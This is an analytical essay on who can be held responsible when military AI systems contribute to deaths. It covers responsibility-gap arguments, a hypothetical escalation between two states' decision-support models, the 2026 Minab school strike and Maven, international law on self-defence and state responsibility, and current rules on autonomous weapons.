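1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Once a machine keeps learning from its surroundings, neither its maker nor its operator can do this.
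3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) uses a similar gap to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered.

1. Killing in war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits and could not predict its choices.
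3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Therefore, armed forces should not use such weapons.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks the least an army owes the people it kills is for someone to answer for their deaths.

In the standoff, a captain decided to fire, so Sparrow's argument does not apply directly. But people can also fail to predict what machines will do when the machines neither learn nor choose targets. The two booksellers' pricing programs followed fixed rules, yet their owners did not foresee that the programs would raise the price of a book about flies to $23 million. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls this emergent behaviour, in which the parts of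 a complex system interact in ways that nobody programmed, making it hard to assign responsibility. Its example is a single battle-management system, but in the standoff the parts belong to two enemies, so no engineer could have tested them together.

### Replies to the argument

Many people would answer that commanders accept the risk when they deploy a system. An artillery officer can't predict exactly where each shell will land, but this does not excuse firing towards a village. Sparrow objects that shells do not make choices, and that the more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for the result.

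The reply works better for the standoff than for Sparrow's aircraft. A's government could have known that moderate responses can add up to a spiral. If it relied on the model without looking into this, it took a reckless risk and deserves blame for that, even though it did not foresee this particular sinking. But suppose A did look into it, and found that its response factor of 0.9 and B's of 1.0 made the exchange die away. B then updated its software, which raised its factor to 1.2. If A took every reasonable precaution and B had no idea that 1.2 was too high, there is still a gap.

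Other philosophers propose sharing responsibility or assigning it in advance. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) proposes dividing responsibility among the developers, politicians and officers who set the conditions under which a weapon acts. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) suggests that a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does.

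Signing such an agreement would not make the conduct of A's defence minister any worse, so it probably could not make the minister blameworthy. It would do more for accountability, because everyone would know who had to answer to parliament after a disaster. A minister who has to sign will also want to see the tests. But the minister could sensibly sign only for A's conduct, since nobody in A can inspect B's software.

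In a third group of replies, writers accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters much. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand all but the rarest floods, and if such a flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. They argue that the same can be true of an autonomous weapon that keeps the risk to people tolerably low. Danaher has argued that some gaps are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the guilt of making it. Wars fought without autonomous weapons have gaps too, and historians still disagree about who was to blame for the outbreak of war in 1914.

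The comparison with bridges is a good one, but it assumes that someone investigates a collapse and that engineers then change the design, and armed forces often lack such a process. Under an international rule, air accident investigators work to prevent accidents and not to apportion blame, yet airlines still have to deal with their findings. Accountability is therefore possible even when nobody can be blamed, as long as a forum can find out what happened and make someone change what caused it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his view, the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides.

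### Many hands, including the supplier's

Even when people deserve blame, outsiders may be unable to tell who they are. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. This problem differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame, because several people may partly meet them.

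Suppose that in the standoff, three duty commanders on A's side gave ten approvals in total, and each approval raised the chance of a clash by one percentage point. Few forums would punish anyone for a one-point increase. Thompson proposes judging each official by what that official did or failed to do, including failing to correct a faulty procedure. Under that standard, an officer who noticed on the sixth day that A's patrols were causing A's alarms, and told nobody, would be answerable for not reporting it.

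Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in programming, safety engineering and the handling of complaints. She named three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them.

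That last obstacle matters for the company that supplied A's model. Its engineers may be the only people who know how heavily the model relies on counting fuel trucks, and they may have set the threshold for an alarm. But the company owes its duties to A, under a contract that probably limits its liability, and the families of B's sailors have no contract with it. The company can also truthfully say that the model did what A ordered.

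### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its owners. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft they seldom flew by hand at that height. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

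The person closest to an automated system's failure is sometimes at fault. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors had already found no basis for charging the company.

In the standoff, the captain of A's frigate is the obvious crumple zone. The captain had perhaps a minute to decide, and did not choose the model, the readiness level or the five-kilometre rule. A court martial could examine that minute in detail without considering the nine days before it.

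Software may have the opposite effect on people further from the trigger. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that humans remain responsible for mistakes made with AI, but that AI can stop them from feeling responsible and so make them more willing to use force. Zampaglione and colleagues call this a "moral buffer". In the same crisis, A's commanders may feel little responsibility as they approve the model's recommendations each morning, and the captain may then get all the blame on the tenth night.

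### Who could answer for the sinking

| Candidate | What the candidate could explain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A's captain | Why the frigate fired | An explanation of why the ships were so close |
| A's commander | Why each rise in readiness seemed modest | A standard for judging ten modest steps together |
| A's defence minister | Why A bought the model and relied on it | Reliable consequences, since the minister's own party may control parliament |
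| The supplier | How the model produces its estimates | A forum that can question it on behalf of B's families |
| B's commander | Why B's ships were shadowing A's in silence | A forum, since A cannot summon B's officers and B may see its commander only as a victim |
| The two models | Nothing, though engineers can examine their logs | An actor that can justify its conduct or face consequences |

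A's parliament might investigate well and still learn only about A's side of the events, because it has no authority over anyone in B. B's parliament has the same problem. International courts exist, but A and B would have to accept their jurisdiction. What the law requires of commanders and states is a separate question.

Governments have sometimes created a shared forum after an incident. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats. Two fishermen died at once and one trawler sank. Britain and Russia agreed to an international commission of five admirals, one British, one Russian and three from other countries. It heard witnesses in Paris and found that no torpedo boats had been present. Most of its members held that the Russian admiral had not been justified in opening fire, and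 Russia paid compensation. The commission needed both governments' consent to meet and could not punish the admiral, but it produced a single account of what had happened.

### Two halves of one record

A commission on the sinking in the standoff would need more than witnesses. For every round of the exchange, and from each side, it would need:

- the sensor data as the model received them;
- the version of the model, its settings and its alarm threshold;
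- the recommendation, and how it looked on the commander's screen;
- the commander's decision and reasons;
- the order as sent, the order as received, and what the ships then did.

The clocks on both sides would also have to match, or investigators could not tell which move came first. Rerunning the models would not replace these records, because language models can give different answers to the same question and A may have switched to a new version since the crisis.

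Each side's half of the record can be accurate and still mislead. In the earlier case, A means to answer each move at 0.95 times its size, and each side's model overestimates the other's moves by 10%. If B makes a move of size 100, A's records show that A answered 110 with 104.5, a factor of 0.95. B's records show that A answered 100 with about 115, a factor of 1.15. A's actual factor was 1.045, and nobody can calculate it without both B's record of what B did and A's record of what A did. Each government could publish its own logs in good faith and accuse the other of lying.

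Both governments will have classified those logs. If A showed B what its sensors had detected, B would learn how to hide from them. But for this calculation, the two sides would need to exchange only the time and size of their own moves, which the other side had already partly observed. Each could also deposit a digital fingerprint of its daily log with a neutral state. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the log, but it would no longer match if someone later changed an entry. It could not show that the original entries were true, so investigators would also want an outside check, such as commercial satellite images of the ships.

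### The school in Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, should be a much easier case. One state chose the target, fired the missiles and holds most of the records, and nothing published suggests that an Iranian AI system played any part. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

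Sources disagree about how many people died. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites the local prosecutor's count of 156 (120 pupils, 26 teachers and ten others). Arab News reports at least 168, and The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reported at least 175 in March. A journalist quoted that month in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any number.

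The error in the target data is fairly well established. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system with no link to the main target database. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

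AI's role is less clear. According to the officials, the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Why they expected this is unknown. Albergotti's sources place the error earlier, with the people who built the target lists, and argue that AI might have prevented it, since an ordinary internet search would have found the school. Both accounts may be right, if some people left the error in the database and others missed it because they assumed the software would catch it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the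 available reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts provide. This is a clear example of many hands, because some users took for granted a check that the supplier had never agreed to make. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. The feature may prevent another Minab, but it does not settle who should have made the check in February.

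### What the inquiries have produced

By early March, a preliminary review had found that the United States was probably responsible. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then announced a formal investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it". A general from outside Central Command led it, which gave it some independence, although Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, had ordered it. By September, officials were saying that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not come out before the elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon still had not released it.

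The public therefore still lacks an official account of who approved the target, what Maven displayed, and whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and held that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". But the mission had no power to impose consequences on the United States. Its report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, although international courts might one day use it as evidence.

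Congress has more power, and some members have tried to use it. A provision in the House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. In October, a Pentagon official was still calling the investigation ongoing. The Pentagon could put off the deadline by leaving the investigation open, so a fixed date would be harder to avoid.

American families have had better access to a forum. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army briefed at least three of the families on its investigation in mid-November. One relative said her briefing lasted about three hours, and several relatives were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. Still, a general had to meet with them and take their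 questions. The parents in Minab are in the same position as B's families in the standoff, because the officers who could explain the deaths work for a state that is not accountable to them.

### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon once had more staff working to prevent such errors and learn from them. In 2022, it adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. A 13 May report by the DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated how well the department had carried out that plan, not the Minab strike itself.

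The inspector general found progress until 2025, including a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports the inspector general's findings that meetings then stopped and the programme lost staff and some of its funding, although nobody had formally decided its future. As a result, the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون* adds that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 main objectives by the end of 2025.

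Accountability is harder when there is no formal decision, because no single official has to justify one. When members of Congress accused the Army of breaking the law, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation rather than an attempt to end the programme.

A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the evaluation a "whitewash" that understated the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security reports concern about the office's independence, because the Trump administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and his successor had earlier ties to the administration. But the office had begun the evaluation before the change of government, and many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict.

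It is uncertain whether the cuts contributed to the deaths in Minab. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school before the strike. Such reviews were routine by then but not compulsory, and officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

The effect on later checks is easier to see. The inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm. The Intercept says the database could have helped verify reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, which the commander of the Iran war said the United States could not corroborate. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the centre has gone from 40 staff to nine, that those who remain may not investigate Minab, and that service members now use Maven and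 another AI tool to assess which civilians are near a target. If Maven uses the same outdated entry both to recommend a target and to look for civilians around it, the check for civilians will repeat the error in the recommendation.

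## What the law asks of commanders and states

When A's frigate sank the patrol ship, A used force against another state, which international law normally prohibits. Lawyers would ask whether A had a right to use force, whether anyone on A's side committed a crime, and whether A owes B anything. The answers can differ, because a state may have to pay for a killing even if no court could convict anyone of it.

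### Self-defence on a model's warning

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force, but a commander with minutes to decide would have to rely on Article 51, which preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council at once.

For the first nine days, neither A nor B needs the exception, because patrolling and recalling crews are not uses of force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that American military exercises near Nicaragua's border were not an unlawful threat in the circumstances. Each rise in readiness is therefore probably lawful, and the Charter has no rule to stop a series of lawful steps from ending in a battle.

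Under the same judgment, only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, so a minor border incident does not entitle the victim state to respond with war. The United States has long rejected this distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if nothing milder, such as a protest or a radio warning, would stop the attack, and it is proportionate if it does no more than is needed to stop the attack. If one of B's coastal batteries fires on A's frigate, A may destroy the battery but may not bombard B's capital.

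Whether a state may strike before an attack begins is an older dispute. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Read literally, Article 51 rules out even a strike that meets this test. But many governments accept a right to act against an imminent attack, and Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, endorsed it in *In Larger Freedom* (2005). There is much less support for attacking a state because it may become dangerous in a few years.

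No court has said how probable an attack must be. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published principles for responding to attacks by terrorist groups. They list probability among several factors, including the likely scale of the harm and whether the state will have a later chance to act with less damage. A would have a very weak case for force on a single alarm that means a 9% chance of attack. At 67% the case is stronger, but force is not yet necessary if A can still check the alarm or telephone B.

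Under Webster's test, the legal case for striking first is strongest when there is no time to deliberate, which is also when A's commander is least able to find out that the alarm is false. A state that stations its fleet so far forward that it has only five minutes' warning makes a mistaken strike more likely and, perhaps, easier to defend in court.

### Iran Air 655 and the honest mistake

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. The ship's combat system showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew took it for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The ship sent some of its radio warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the pilots did not respond to the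 others. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. In Resolution 616, the Council expressed distress and welcomed an investigation by the UN's civil aviation agency, but did not decide whether the shooting was lawful. Iran sued at the ICJ in 1989, but a 1996 settlement ended the case, so the most relevant precedent for a mistaken shooting in a crisis contains no ruling. Families received *ex gratia* (voluntary) payments of $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim.

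Some lawyers hold that an honest and reasonable belief in an attack is enough to justify self-defence, because governments can only act on what they know at the time. Others hold that the attack must be real. The ICJ's judgment in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003) favours the stricter view. In October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and three days later US warships destroyed two Iranian oil platforms in response. The court held that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. It also called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", with no room for discretion.

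That ruling is not conclusive, because the court was applying a 1955 treaty between the two countries. It also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, since the attacks had not breached the treaty's guarantee of free commerce. Still, a government that fired because its model indicated an attack should expect the judges to ask for evidence of the attack itself. The output of A's model, with its 99% detection rate, would be evidence only of why A believed there was an attack.

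### Two mistaken defenders

Suppose that states A and B each have a model that wrongly predicts the other is about to fire, and both fleets fire at the same moment. Both states broke the law if it requires an actual attack, since neither faced one, but both acted lawfully if a reasonable belief is enough. In the second case, the two countries are at war and neither is the aggressor.

The permissive view is even weaker if A fires a minute earlier. In the *Ministries* case of 1949, an American tribunal at Nuremberg held that there can be no self-defence against self-defence. Under that rule, if A's belief made its strike lawful, B's sailors would have no right to fire back at the ships attacking them, which hardly anyone would accept.

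Criminal law distinguishes justified acts from excused ones. A justified act is lawful, so its target may not resist it. An excused act is still wrong, but the person who did it is not blamed. If state A attacks state B by mistake, and the mistake can only excuse A, then B may defend itself, A may not treat B's reply as a new act of aggression, and A owes compensation.

This gives a court a sensible way to judge the exchange afterwards, but it does not help the fleets stop fighting, because once A's first missile lands, B really is under attack. A, still unaware of its mistake, will probably take B's return fire as proof that its model was right.

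### When a person commits a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high standard for guilt. Under Article 30, a person is normally criminally responsible only if they acted with intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the consequence or have known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted these words to require virtual certainty.

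A's captain meant to sink the patrol ship. But on the usual definition, an armed conflict exists as soon as two states use force against each other, and killing enemy sailors in an armed conflict is not in itself a war crime. Starting an unlawful war can be the crime of aggression, but only if the breach of the UN Charter is manifest, and only people in effective control of a state's political or military action can commit it. A president who sincerely believed a false alarm would have a good defence.

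Suppose the captain had sunk a trawler and killed 12 fishermen. Intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime, but a captain who thought there was a 30% chance that the boat was a trawler did not know it was one. Another court might still convict. In the trial of General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

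Courts have also acquitted people who made honest mistakes. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind his retreating army. A tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this charge, because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary. An officer who trusted a well-tested model could argue the same, unless he had ignored signs that it was wrong.

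Command responsibility extends liability to superiors. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he:

- knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to;
- failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, or to refer them for investigation;
- by failing to control his forces properly, allowed the crimes to happen.

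This rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which limits its use in cases involving AI, even though "should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. Software cannot be a criminal subordinate, and everyone in the standoff followed lawful orders, so the rule would not make A's commander liable.

The duty to take precautions fits better, because it concerns what people do before they fire. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose means that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. At sea, the article requires "all reasonable precautions". The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds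 all states.

Article 57 bears directly on Minab. If an ordinary internet search could have identified the school, the search was probably feasible. Likewise, if A's staff have 20 minutes to identify a boat and a patrol aircraft is nearby, they should use the aircraft instead of relying on the model. But failing to take precautions is not a separate crime under the Rome Statute, so a prosecutor would still have to prove one of the crimes it lists.

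These rules concern an attack and what the people behind it knew about its target, so none of them fits an interaction that nobody foresaw. In the standoff, A's commanders approved ten rises in readiness, none of which was an attack, and did not foresee how B would respond. Even the officer who noticed on the sixth day that A's patrols were causing A's alarms knew only that a clash had become more likely. National military law might cover that officer. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. But a court of the officer's own side would hear the case, if anyone brought it, and the US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Flight 655.

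### When the state has to answer

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is found guilty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat many of these articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the conduct and make full reparation for the injury.

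Attribution is easy in the standoff. A's navy is an organ of the state, so its officers' official acts count as A's conduct, even if they exceed their orders. The articles do not mention software, but A could not avoid responsibility by claiming that the model made the decision, since A's officers installed it and acted on its recommendations. A would also be responsible for the actions of coastal batteries it leaves in automatic mode. The law avoids the moral responsibility gap by holding the state responsible whether or not any person deserves blame.

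Proving a breach can be harder. The articles do not themselves require fault, but some of the obligations they enforce do. A state that took every feasible precaution has complied with Article 57 even if its missile kills civilians. On the stricter view of self-defence, a state that uses force by mistake breaches the prohibition on force however careful it was, so B's best claim over its 40 sailors is that A had no right to fire at all.

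State A might plead *force majeure*, the excuse for an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond a state's control. The plea would almost certainly fail, because the event must have made it materially impossible for A to meet its obligation, and A's captain could have held fire. A state also cannot use the plea if its own conduct brought about the situation, and A's patrols helped to bring this one about.

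Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, such as allies that jointly carry out a raid. The victim can claim against any of them but cannot recover more than its loss. A and B did not act together, so Article 47 does not apply and each is responsible for its own conduct. Under Article 39, a court would also take account of B's contribution to its own injury if B had been negligent, for example by ordering its patrol ships to keep radio silence next to armed frigates.

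A neutral state would have a stronger claim. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, although it did not establish who had laid them. It ordered Albania to pay the full £843,947 that Britain claimed. If A and B both knew that their fleets were close to firing, a state whose trawler sank in the crossfire could make a similar claim against either.

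*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), by a group of scholars led by André Nollkaemper, proposes that states share responsibility when their separate wrongful acts contribute to a single injury that cannot be divided between them. This fits the standoff better than anything in the 2001 articles, but it would not apply if the harm came from 20 lawful increases in readiness, ten on each side, because it requires wrongful acts.

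### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons may cause serious violations of the laws of war without anyone acting wilfully, so that nobody can be convicted of a crime. Crootof proposes treating these violations as torts, which are civil wrongs for which victims can claim compensation. States should be strictly liable, meaning that they would have to pay however careful they had been. Crootof's later article *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war, whatever the weapon.

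Strict liability compensates victims and gives states a reason to prevent harm. Under present law, state A can often expect to pay nothing if it sinks an innocent trawler. Under strict liability, if A expected to sink one every ten years and pay 50 million in compensation each time, a check that prevented the sinkings would be worth up to 5 million a year to A.

Critics can reply that putting a price on civilian deaths looks like a licence to cause them, especially for a rich state. The 2016 version could also lead a government to choose a less accurate weapon operated by a person, because only autonomous weapons would trigger automatic payment. The 2022 version avoids this by covering all weapons, but it would cost states much more, so they would be less likely to accept it. Even states that agree to a claims process may not pay. Eritrea and Ethiopia set up a joint commission after their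 war of 1998–2000. In 2009 it awarded each of them more than $160 million, but neither is known to have paid the other.

The scheme has two further weaknesses in the standoff. It covers only harm to civilians, so the families of B's sailors would get nothing. It also requires identifying whose system caused the harm, but in an escalatory spiral both sides' systems cause it.

Space law addresses that second problem. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state pays for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault. If objects from two states collide and the debris injures people in a third country, that country can claim the whole sum from either state. The two then divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish it. A similar rule for military AI would let the trawler's owners collect without reconstructing the exchange from two sets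 of classified logs. A and B would use the logs to argue over their shares of the cost, which would give both some incentive to keep good ones.

### Which rules cover AI

The rules described so far apply to any weapon. Governments have also adopted or proposed rules for new weapons or for AI in particular, but hardly any of these cover advice from AI systems or how two systems interact.

| Rule | Legal status | Decision support | Interaction between opposing systems |
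|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 36 (1977) | Binding on its parties | Disputed | Not expressly |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | Only through tests against an enemy that adapts |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Political commitment | Yes | No |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Political commitment | No | No |
| UN expert group's elements (2026) | Basis for further talks | No, they concern weapons | No |

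Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Klaudia Klonowska has argued that this review should cover decision-support systems that shape how a force attacks. Her reading is reasonable, since a program that ranks targets can influence who dies more than the choice of missile does. But each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them, and a reviewer in one state could find that its model can be used lawfully without considering the opposing state's model.

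Legal reviews are also becoming faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an American memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. Under it, lawyers should complete their review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face an extensive review. This makes sense for a single sensor, but in the standoff, the sensors supply the misread signals that drive the exchange.

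### Directive 3000.09

The current US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. Senior officials must approve certain systems before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Congress now requires notice of such waivers.

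The directive also requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. No other rule in the table comes as close to addressing interaction between opposing systems, but the tests show only whether a weapon still works when the enemy responds. A weapon could pass by defeating every countermeasure, and that success might frighten the enemy into escalating.

The directive applies only to weapons, so A's readiness model would fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would cover Maven when it recommends targets. It would probably still leave out a model that recommends how many ships to send, because that recommendation need not lead to a strike.

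On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions because different groups use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

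American targeting doctrine has moved towards autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that officials approved a revision in April without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but provides none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

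For decision support, the Pentagon relies on softer rules. In 2021 it issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some meant to improve tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small sample of more than 300. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

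Congress could make some of this binding. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Humans had that authority throughout the standoff.

### Promises between governments

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could order a launch because of a model's warning of incoming missiles and still comply with the statement.

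The United States had earlier proposed broader wording. The February 2023 version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy called for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would have covered early warning and advice. The version that other states began to endorse that November omitted the passage.

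The declaration's remaining text covers decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states commit to training that reduces automation bias, to testing, and to being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state applies these safeguards to its own systems, and in the standoff neither system behaves in an unintended way.

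### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The only negotiations that include all the major military powers take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked for three years on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Its chair told a United Nations meeting that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements leave open whether the instrument would be binding.

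According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained earlier in the year that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Of these, predictability matters most when opposing systems interact, because no state can test its weapons against the enemy's actual software.

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The United States wanted five more years of work on a non-binding text, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which relayed a Newsweek report on an American working paper. The United States argued in the paper that states can update non-binding rules more quickly and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

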